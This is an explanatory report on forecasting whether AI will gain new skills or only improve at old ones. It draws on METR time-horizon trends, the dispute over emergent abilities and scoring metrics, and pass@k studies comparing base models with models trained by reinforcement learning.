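# Will AI gain new skills or only improve at old ones? What extrapolating capability trends shows

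## The two forecasts and the terms needed to compare them

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually concern how fast it will improve, but they also rest on an often unstated assumption about which kinds of work it will improve at. AI may keep improving at what it already does well, such as writing computer code, and stay poor at the rest, or it may become able to do kinds of work it now fails at. Which of these happens matters to anyone choosing an occupation or a policy that has to remain sound for several years.

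A skill here means the ability to do a recognisable kind of task well enough to be useful, at a stated level of reliability. The definition includes reliability because a system that fills in only one in ten tax returns correctly is no use to an accountant. The *fixed-skills forecast* is that AI will improve at what it can already do and gain few or no new skills. In a common version, AI becomes superhuman at code and mathematics but never learns to plan strategy well or rewire a house. The *new-skills forecast* is that AI will also learn to do kinds of task it cannot do now, and strategy and physical work are obvious candidates.

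Both forecasts are compatible with fast progress, though the breadth of AI's skills is easily confused with the speed of its progress. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, presents four scenarios for 2030 developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the scenario where progress slows, AI reasons well about structured problems but handles physical tasks only in controlled places such as factories. In the scenario where rapid progress continues, AI does many professional tasks that would take a person a month, and some physical work outside controlled settings. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible. In these scenarios, faster progress comes with a wider range of skills, but AI could also progress quickly in a narrow range, for example by surpassing every living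 mathematician by 2030 while still being unable to fix a tap.

In *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static*, an essay published in the newsletter Philosophical Multicore on 24 August 2026, Michael Dickens argues that we should expect AI to gain new skills. He observes that most of the impressive things today's best systems do are in areas where AI was nearly useless five years earlier, such as programming and arithmetic. The simplest extrapolation from that record is that AI will gain more new skills. Predicting steady improvement without new skills is therefore a strong claim that conflicts with recent history.

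Dickens accepts that the fixed-skills view may turn out to be true, but objects that nobody has a strong reason to believe it. Dickens also declines to predict new skills with much confidence, or to say in what order they would come. Other parts of the essay are bolder. Dickens writes that a correct extrapolation is that "AI will soon learn to do the things it's currently bad at". An earlier essay in the same series, *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (2026), allowed for only two futures: progress slows down, or superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. To show that fixed skills are a poor default, it may be enough that AI has gained skills recently and that nothing obvious has changed since. The claim that AI will soon do what it now does badly also requires some idea of which skills are within reach, and when.

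Ege Erdil had reached a similar expectation in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, a March 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI, but he distrusted extrapolation as a basis for it. The two forecasters both expect new skills but disagree about whether past trends are the right grounds for expecting them, partly because "extrapolation" covers several different procedures.

### Zeroth-order and first-order extrapolation

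Extrapolating means predicting a quantity's future from its past. In the lecture notes *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, Jacob Steinhardt distinguishes two simple ways to do this. Zeroth-order extrapolation means predicting that a quantity will stay the same. A student whose last three homework assignments took between 12 and 16 hours should expect the next one to take about as long, even if it looks quick. First-order extrapolation means predicting that a quantity will keep changing at its recent rate. If the three assignments took 10, 12 and 14 hours, in that order, the first-order forecast for the next is 16 hours. The zeroth-order forecast is 14 hours if it uses the latest figure, or 12 if it uses the average of the three.

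If a quantity now stands at *x* and has lately changed by *r* a year, the zeroth-order forecast for *h* years ahead is *x*, and the first-order forecast is *x* + *rh*. When a quantity grows by multiplying, forecasters usually apply the first-order rule to its logarithm. This assumes a constant doubling time, so the forecast for a quantity that doubles every *d* years is *x* × 2^(*h*/*d*).

Extrapolating a trend takes only easy arithmetic, but choosing which quantity to extrapolate is hard. Steinhardt's main example is the coronavirus in late February 2020. A forecaster who extrapolated the rising number of cases would have expected serious trouble within weeks, while one who extrapolated the number of free intensive-care beds would have expected little change, because that number had barely moved. Both would have used accurate data, but the one who looked at cases would have been right.

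Steinhardt does not always favor extending a trend. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that rate it would make up more than half of the US economy by 2035. Here Steinhardt would sooner trust the zeroth-order forecast that the economy will keep roughly its present shape. He gives no general rule for such conflicts and leaves finding one to his students as an exercise. Extending a trend therefore requires choosing which quantity to extrapolate. For AI, most of the candidates come from tests of language models.

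### How developers train and test language models

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights by training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. Many models now also handle images and sound, and with suitable software they can operate a computer for many steps at a time. Because developers don't specify each ability individually, they have to test a finished model to find out what it can do. Bengio and colleagues state that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge.

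Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the model broad knowledge and a command of language. Developers then refine the model. The refinement method most relevant to this report is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward is based on people's judgements. For verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results a computer can check easily and automatically, it can be based on whether the output passes the check, such as whether a program passes its tests or the answer to a sum is right.

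The reliance on automatic checks is one possible reason the fixed-skills forecast could be right. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, treats this difference as central to the current debate. If training works mainly where checking is easy, AI might improve quickly on verifiable tasks and stay roughly where it is on others. But practice on verifiable tasks might also help with the rest.

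Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A well-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and better models may still spread the scores out again. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in their study were saturated. MMLU has also become saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90 on it and that developers of some recent models no longer report a score, though a developer can have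 other reasons for leaving a benchmark out.

Saturation makes benchmark trends hard to extrapolate. A score cannot pass 100%, so the trend line flattens even if the models keep improving. Benchmark designers also choose the tasks in advance, so a rising score is evidence of improvement at those tasks but no evidence about new skills the designers didn't think to include.

The time horizon is an attempt by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to create a measure with no built-in ceiling. It is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks and times them. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve for the model's chance of success as the human time increases. The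 time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, it was about two hours and 17 minutes.

GPT-5's two-hour figure measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people on the tasks they get right. The figure also does not cover everything a person could do in two hours, since most of the tasks belong to software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. The scale has no upper limit, but any set of tasks can measure only up to a certain difficulty, and by May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It moved to longer and more open-ended tasks in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*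 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that measuring those capabilities was becoming more difficult.

### Three quantities to extrapolate

A forecaster can extrapolate how well AI performs a kind of task, how fast that performance improves, or how many kinds of task AI can do. People call each of these "the trend."

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, based a forecast on the level of performance. The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate they would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because there were signs of a faster recent pace. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours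 for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

Cotra's adjustment shows how much a forecast depends on the doubling time. Bengio and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months over six years, for a stricter version of the measure that requires 80% success. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's plot. In a year, five hours would grow to about 16 hours if doubling took seven months, and to 40 if it took four. A forecaster can also assume that the rate will keep rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not be general.

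Neither the level of AI performance nor its rate of improvement determines how many kinds of task AI will be able to do. The time horizon for software could double every four months for years without AI learning to do anything except software. The two forecasts differ over this third quantity, the range of skills. Both make a first-order extrapolation of performance, but the new-skills forecast also makes a first-order extrapolation of the range of skills, while the fixed-skills forecast makes a zeroth-order one. Supporters of either forecast can claim to be following the data, much as the two forecasters of February 2020 could. Dickens's claim that new skills are the simplest extrapolation is about the range of skills, and a critic can accept every benchmark chart and still ask why that is the right quantity to extrapolate.

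All three quantities are hard to measure, and the range of skills is the hardest. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that any claim about the size of an improvement needs a scale on which each step means the same amount of "better", just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of "hotter", and that AI capability has no such scale. The time horizon, for example, lacks one. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A steady doubling time between 3 and 30 minutes would overstate how steadily the models were improving.

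There is no unit for measuring the range of skills, not even a flawed one. Programming could count as one skill or fifty, so forecasters can divide up the work in whichever way shows the growth, or lack of growth, they want to show. Either side could cite a case from METR's November tests, in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a job that takes judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Whether AI lacks this skill or is acquiring it depends on the standard chosen and how often a model has to meet it.

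## What separates a new skill from an improved one

Dickens points to past gains in programming and arithmetic. These gains support the new-skills forecast only if AI went from lacking those abilities to having them. If earlier models could already program badly and later ones just program better, the gains fit the fixed-skills forecast equally well.

A model could count as having a new skill when its results become good enough to use, when it starts doing a different kind of task, or when it succeeds at something earlier models failed at on every attempt. The same model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Three pairs of tasks illustrate the differences: adding long numbers rather than short ones, writing a program rather than completing a line of code, and proving a new theorem rather than solving a set exercise.

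### Becoming good enough to use

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or digits. Suppose a model writes a five-digit answer to a sum one digit at a time, and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is right only if all five digits are, so the chance of success is *p*^5.

| Chance that each digit is right | One-digit answer right | Five-digit answer right | Twenty-digit answer right | Average wrong digits in five |
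|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 33% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.05 |

As *p*, the accuracy on a single digit, rises from 0.8 to 0.99, a gain of 19 percentage points, accuracy on the five-digit answer rises by 62 points. Someone who checks only whether the whole sum is right sees a useless model become a fairly dependable one, even though accuracy on each digit rose gradually. At *p* = 0.95, the same model looks competent at short sums and poor at very long ones.

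A user who accepts a right answer half the time can say the skill appeared when *p* reached 0.87, while a user who needs 99 right answers in 100 has to wait until *p* reaches 0.998.

Similar arithmetic applies to code. If a 50-line program works only when every line is right, a model that gets 90% of lines right will produce a working program about once in 200 attempts. At 99% it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. Real programming is more forgiving, because a model can run the program, see the error and fix it. Usefulness also depends on the user. A programmer can benefit from a tool that gets two lines in three right, because they notice the mistakes. A person who can't program gets nothing from the tool until whole programs work, so the same improvement gives the programmer a better tool and the non-programmer a new ability.

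The required reliability can also be very low when a computer can check the output, as it can with mathematical proofs. A model that finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts is useful to a mathematician, because the checker rejects the other 999. A tutor that is right that rarely is useless to a student who wants help with a set exercise. By the standard of usefulness, a model could therefore become able to contribute new theorems while still too unreliable to teach.

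### Doing a different kind of task

Adding long numbers takes the same procedure as adding short ones, only with more steps. A model that progresses from two digits to twenty has therefore improved at addition rather than gained a new skill, however useful the change is. Writing a program seems different in kind from completing a line of code, because the model has to decide what the parts should be and keep them consistent instead of continuing somebody else's design.

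The mathematical case is less clear. The solution to an exercise and the proof of a new theorem are both chains of valid steps. But a student knows that an exercise has a solution, and has usually just learned the method, while a researcher may have to find out whether the statement is true. Whether research is a separate kind of task depends on whether one classifies tasks by what they produce or by what they require.

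Looking inside the model can make the classification less arbitrary. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) propose reserving the word "emergence" for cases in which a model succeeds at a task by using a new, simpler internal representation that it has formed. By a standard like this, a model that learned how to carry digits would have gained a new skill, while one that memorised a longer list of sums would not. The standard is hard to apply. Researchers don't yet know which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings.

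### Succeeding where earlier models never did

If a new skill is defined as one the earlier model could not perform, "could not" has to mean "did not, in a stated number of attempts". Language models choose tokens by probability, so almost any answer has some chance of appearing. Even random digits give the right five-digit answer about once in 100,000 attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below about 2.3%. It counts a problem as within the model's ability if the model succeeds at least one time in eight. In the five-digit sum, a model would move from the first category to the second as *p* rose from about 0.47 to 0.66. It would still get most of its sums wrong at that point, so a model can meet this standard for having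 a skill long before anyone would want to rely on it.

Whether a skill looks new also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model gets each of a problem's five steps right 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. It would probably fail all 128 attempts, but in 2,000 attempts it could expect nearly five successes. If its accuracy rises to 70% per step, it solves the problem 17% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, while other researchers would call it making a latent ability reliable. Experiments on reinforcement learning bear on which description is better.

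The result of a test also depends on how testers prompt the model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if researchers can draw it out by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, and absent if the model needs further training to acquire it. A model that fails when asked for an immediate answer may succeed when asked to write out its working, so a fair test has to include both prompts.

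A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so researchers check whether it scores above chance. Even a clear failure to do so can be misleading. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that Google's PaLM, which was about three times as large as GPT-3, later scored above chance without the design change that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

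New theorems suit this test best. Nobody produces a long, correct proof by luck, so if earlier models tried the same problem many times and failed, a later model's success is good evidence that it gained something new. Proving one theorem is not enough to show a skill, though, because a skill has to extend to other problems of the same kind. Programs are harder to judge because a weak model may occasionally write a short one that works. In that case, a later model that succeeds every time has only improved at an old skill, even though it is the first model reliable enough to use.

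Usefulness is the most relevant of the three standards for forecasting, because it determines what people can do with AI. The number of failed attempts matters more to researchers who want to know where an ability came from. Neither standard requires a sudden change, although the best-known dispute about new abilities in language models came to be mainly about suddenness.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

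In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that extrapolating the smaller models' performance could not have predicted it. The researchers collected published results and plotted each model's score against the amount of computation used to train it. On many tasks the scores stayed close to chance across a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. In a test of arithmetic with small numbers, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, or weights. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion.

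Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection, that a score which gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the correct answer rose even while the ordinary scores stayed flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

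In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the objection, arguing that the jumps came from the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Their central example was the calculation in the table above. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, the score is roughly *p*⁵. This assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged is not quite true, but real models behaved much as the formula predicted. If the metric instead counts wrong digits, the average is 5 × (1 − *p*), which falls linearly as *p* rises.

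"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can result from how answers are scored. It used four GPT-3 models of different sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, the ability seemed to appear abruptly as the models got larger. When the same answers were scored by the number of changes needed to correct them, it improved smoothly. Adding more test questions made very low success rates detectable, and even the smallest models got more problems right than chance would predict.

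Gaps between model sizes can also make progress look more abrupt. Krakauer and colleagues cite scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, the accuracy per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. It would rise by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models, and by about 13 between the second and third. The last step looks abrupt partly because it covers nearly four doublings.

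Schaeffer and colleagues then examined claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the claims involved one of two all-or-nothing metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other requires the model's preferred option in a multiple-choice question to be correct. The jumps they examined in LaMDA's multiple-choice scores disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the truth.

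This was strong evidence that the scoring produced some famous jumps, but it did not show that the scoring produced all of them. The 92% figure shows only which metrics people were using when they reported jumps, so some jumps might remain under another metric. The paper explicitly said it was not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

A smoother metric isn't always a better measure of usefulness. If the right answer is 12,382, then 92,382 has only one wrong digit but is off by 80,000. Forecasters can count wrong digits to see early on that a model is improving, but they need to count fully correct answers to see whether it can do the job yet.

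### Which jumps survive a change of metric

Some jumps do not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and a similar exam called C-Eval, then compared their scores with their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Performance began to improve once the loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the correct option.

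In other cases there is a mathematical reason for a jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. A model with too few layers fails at the problem whichever metric is used.

More recent experiments repeat the same training many times, which developers of large models can rarely afford. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size on sums of up to 35 digits, varying the random choices in training, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums fairly well and one that did not. The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous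 measure of error.

The proportion of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could easily have seen a sudden jump, if one run failed and the next, larger one succeeded. The difference between those two models would be real, even though the probability of success changes smoothly with size. No run succeeded below a certain size, which was much smaller than the size at which most runs did.

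Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset part of the model 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up a tenth of the mixture, some versions never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored at or above chance. This split also persisted under a continuous metric. The groups differed mainly in whether they had learned the format, so the result is better evidence about how models learn than about whether they gain useful new skills.

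Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps. They studied small language models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability a model assigned to the correct next token stayed very low and then shot up between one saved version and the next. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all those with at least 160 million parameters did, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

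The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which control the earlier tokens it draws on when it chooses the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns from the version saved just after the jump into the version saved just before it, the earlier version gained most of the missing performance. This is direct evidence that the model had acquired something specific. The saved versions were mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so the change may have been more gradual than it looked, but it took up only a small part of the 143,000-step run.

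*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Tasks that show no jump don't always improve smoothly, however. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, results were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with size, changed direction or suddenly improved.

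The controlled experiments used small models and simple tasks, so they don't establish how often today's largest systems gain abilities suddenly. The forecast that AI will gain new skills doesn't depend on how often that happens. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every case, a model that went from 3% to 95% on five-digit sums would have become able to do them. Smooth progress would, in principle, make it easier to predict when a skill will arrive.

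### The objection that it is the same skill, only better

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that AI has gained any new skills. On this view, a language model has only ever had one skill, predicting text. Adding numbers, writing programs and proving theorems are all ways of doing that, and newer models just do it better.

In a related argument, Krakauer and colleagues say that very few features of language models have much to do with emergence in the technical sense, and that ordinary ideas such as learning and compression describe them well enough. They compare the models to calculators, which have long been better than people at arithmetic without being intelligent. By contrast, Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that a model's abilities are properties of the whole network that nobody can derive from the behaviour of its individual neurons, and that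 people arguing over metrics miss this.

Neither position changes what people can do with the models. Suppose a shop owner asks a model for a stock-control program and gets one that won't run, then asks a newer model a year later and gets one that works. The owner can now do without a programmer, or can have software that was previously too expensive. This is true even if the newer model is only a better predictor of text. The objection may show that "new skill" is the wrong label, but the label doesn't affect a forecast of what AI will be able to do for the shop owner.

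The sceptic also has to describe the future in the same terms as the past. If learning to program was only an improvement in text prediction, then learning to plan a company's strategy would be too. The claim that AI will only get better at what it already does would then be consistent with AI mastering any work that consists of reading and writing, so it would no longer be a forecast of fixed skills. To defend the fixed-skills forecast, the sceptic has to say which tasks AI will not learn through better text prediction, and why.

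The experiments by Baherwani and colleagues are also evidence against the view that AI will only improve at old skills. Their models trained on the same objective throughout, but got better at it by acquiring new, identifiable attention patterns. Improvement on a general measure can therefore consist of many separate acquisitions.

Engineers had to build each function of a calculator separately, and a calculator that can find square roots is no closer to finding logarithms. Krakauer and colleagues contrast this with a mathematician, who applies a few ideas by analogy to many problems. If a model's abilities resemble a collection of calculators, it will gain new skills mainly where developers train it to, whereas abilities like the mathematician's should spread further without special effort. This difference affects how many new skills forecasters should expect and where, but the gains in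 programming are real in either case.

### How finely to divide tasks

Addition also shows how much the number of new skills can depend on the way a forecaster divides up the work. Suppose a model counts as able to do sums of a given length if it gets at least half of them right. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, it can do sums with answers of up to three digits. At 99%, it can manage answers of up to 68 digits. For this same improvement, a forecaster who treats every length as a separate skill will count 65 new skills, someone who distinguishes only short and long addition will count one, and someone who regards addition as a single skill the model already had will count none.

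Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities has this problem. It names 22 abilities, plus a single entry covering many BIG-Bench tasks. Addition appears three times: with three digits, with four or five digits, and with eight digits when the model writes out its working. MMLU also appears three times, for different models and selections of subjects. Merging each set of three into one entry would leave 18 abilities. The list was a reasonable way to present results from different experiments, but its length doesn't measure how many skills AI had gained.

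At the other extreme, someone who counts "working with text" as one skill will find that AI has had it for years and has gained few new skills since. A trend in the number of skills is meaningful only if skills are divided the same way throughout.

A single test item is too narrow to count as a skill. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. A model may fail one item because of ambiguous wording or an error in reading its answer, so one failure does not show that a capability is missing. By the same reasoning, one success does not show that the model has gained a new one. Researchers still have to decide which items are similar. They could group sums by length, by whether they involve carrying, or by whether they appear in a word problem.

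A forecaster can avoid much of the difficulty by fixing the list of tasks, and the level of success required on each, before looking at the results. For example, in 2022 BIG-Bench contained dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Wei and colleagues called such tasks "prime candidates for future emergence", though they added that some abilities might never appear. A forecaster can count how many of those tasks later models can do without deciding afterwards what counts as a new skill. The count would still miss any skill outside the list, such as rewiring a house.

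## Whether training creates skills or brings out latent ones

The strictest test of a new skill is that the earlier model failed on every attempt. Researchers have mostly applied this test to reinforcement learning, comparing the model before this stage of training (the base model) with the same model afterwards. If the trained model solves problems that the base model never solved in a large number of attempts, the training may have created a skill rather than made a latent one reliable.

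### Counting attempts with pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If attempts are independent and each has probability *p* of being right, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right 2% of the time has a pass@10 of 18% and a pass@100 of 87%. A benchmark score is the average pass@k over its problems, which estimates the share the model can solve within *k* attempts.

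Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves eight of them 60% of the time and never solves the other two.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 100 | 87% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The trained model is the better choice for getting an answer at the first attempt. But it can't solve any problem that the base model couldn't, and it can no longer solve two that the base model could.

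To estimate pass@k, researchers usually have the model make *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the number *c* that are right. They then calculate the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* would include at least one right answer. This chance is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With two right answers in ten attempts, the estimated pass@5 is about 78%.

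### Base models catch up with their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k to compare base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a LLaMA-3.1 model with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, which ranged from school word problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. They also tested models on programming and on mathematical questions about images.

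The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through its training. On its training problems, pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5% over 450 steps, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. In a separate comparison on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a group of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including 19 that the base model also solved.

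Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had solved seven of the hardest AIME problems. One case was ambiguous, but for five of the other six, the model had produced valid reasoning at least once. The pattern was the same in programming, where luck is very unlikely to help because a program has to pass every test.

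Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces. Systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch, can discover new strategies by trying moves. But there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves, so a language model depends on its pretraining to produce anything worth rewarding, and that pretraining also limits what the model tries.

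Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's worked solutions, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, kept outperforming its base model by a wide margin as the number of attempts grew. Distillation can therefore give a model new skills, but only ones another model already has. Yue and colleagues limited their negative conclusion to current reinforcement learning methods, and suggested that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might do more.

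### Where the gain comes from

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of a newer model, Qwen3-4B, also caught up with the trained version when given more attempts. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10% to 19.3%, but at 256 attempts the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%.

The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. A replaced token can change everything the base model writes after it, and the responses became nearly twice as long. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

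In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a model trained with reinforcement learning had learned which choices to make at particular points, and these often weren't the ones the base model preferred. If training had only made the model follow its existing preferences more consistently, other ways of doing that should have worked too. A sampling method that favours answers the base model already considers likely brought no consistent improvement on AIME. Where the base and trained models disagreed, using the base model's own first choice after the same opening word gave a pass@1 of 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's choices. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's habit of stopping to check its work, cut accuracy to less than half the base model's.

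The mixture of the base and trained models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model alone. The mixture beat the base model by nearly as much, but that difference could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that reinforcement learning creates solutions the base model could never have found.

### Building a skill out of other skills

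Yue and colleagues used tasks that resemble material in the models' pretraining, which makes it hard to know what the base models had already learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing 25 functions that change strings of letters. One deletes repeated neighbouring letters, and another puts brackets around each letter. Applying them in that order turns "aab" into "ab" and then "«a»«b»". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't tell what a function did from its name.

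An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned each function separately by imitating correct worked answers. In a second stage of training, it saw only the functions' names and received a reward when its final answer was right. The researchers used some of the functions in this second stage and tested the model on combinations of the others.

When the model practised only single functions in the second stage, it reached about 90% accuracy on them but stayed near zero on combinations of three. When it practised combinations of two, its accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on combinations of three and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. A model that instead learned by imitating its own correct answers to the same two-function problems improved very little on longer combinations.

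These gains don't all pass the strict test. If the initial 5% success rate on three-function problems was spread evenly across them, 128 attempts would almost always have included a right answer. The results on five-function problems are stronger evidence. The trained model's lead over the base model grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as in their results. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the earlier study found no new skills partly because its base models could already solve most of the problems given enough attempts, so little in training required new ones.

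The ability to combine functions also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player does arithmetic with the given numbers, using each at most once, to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown but had not practised combining functions solved about 17% of the three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on combined string functions, but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had practised combining string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

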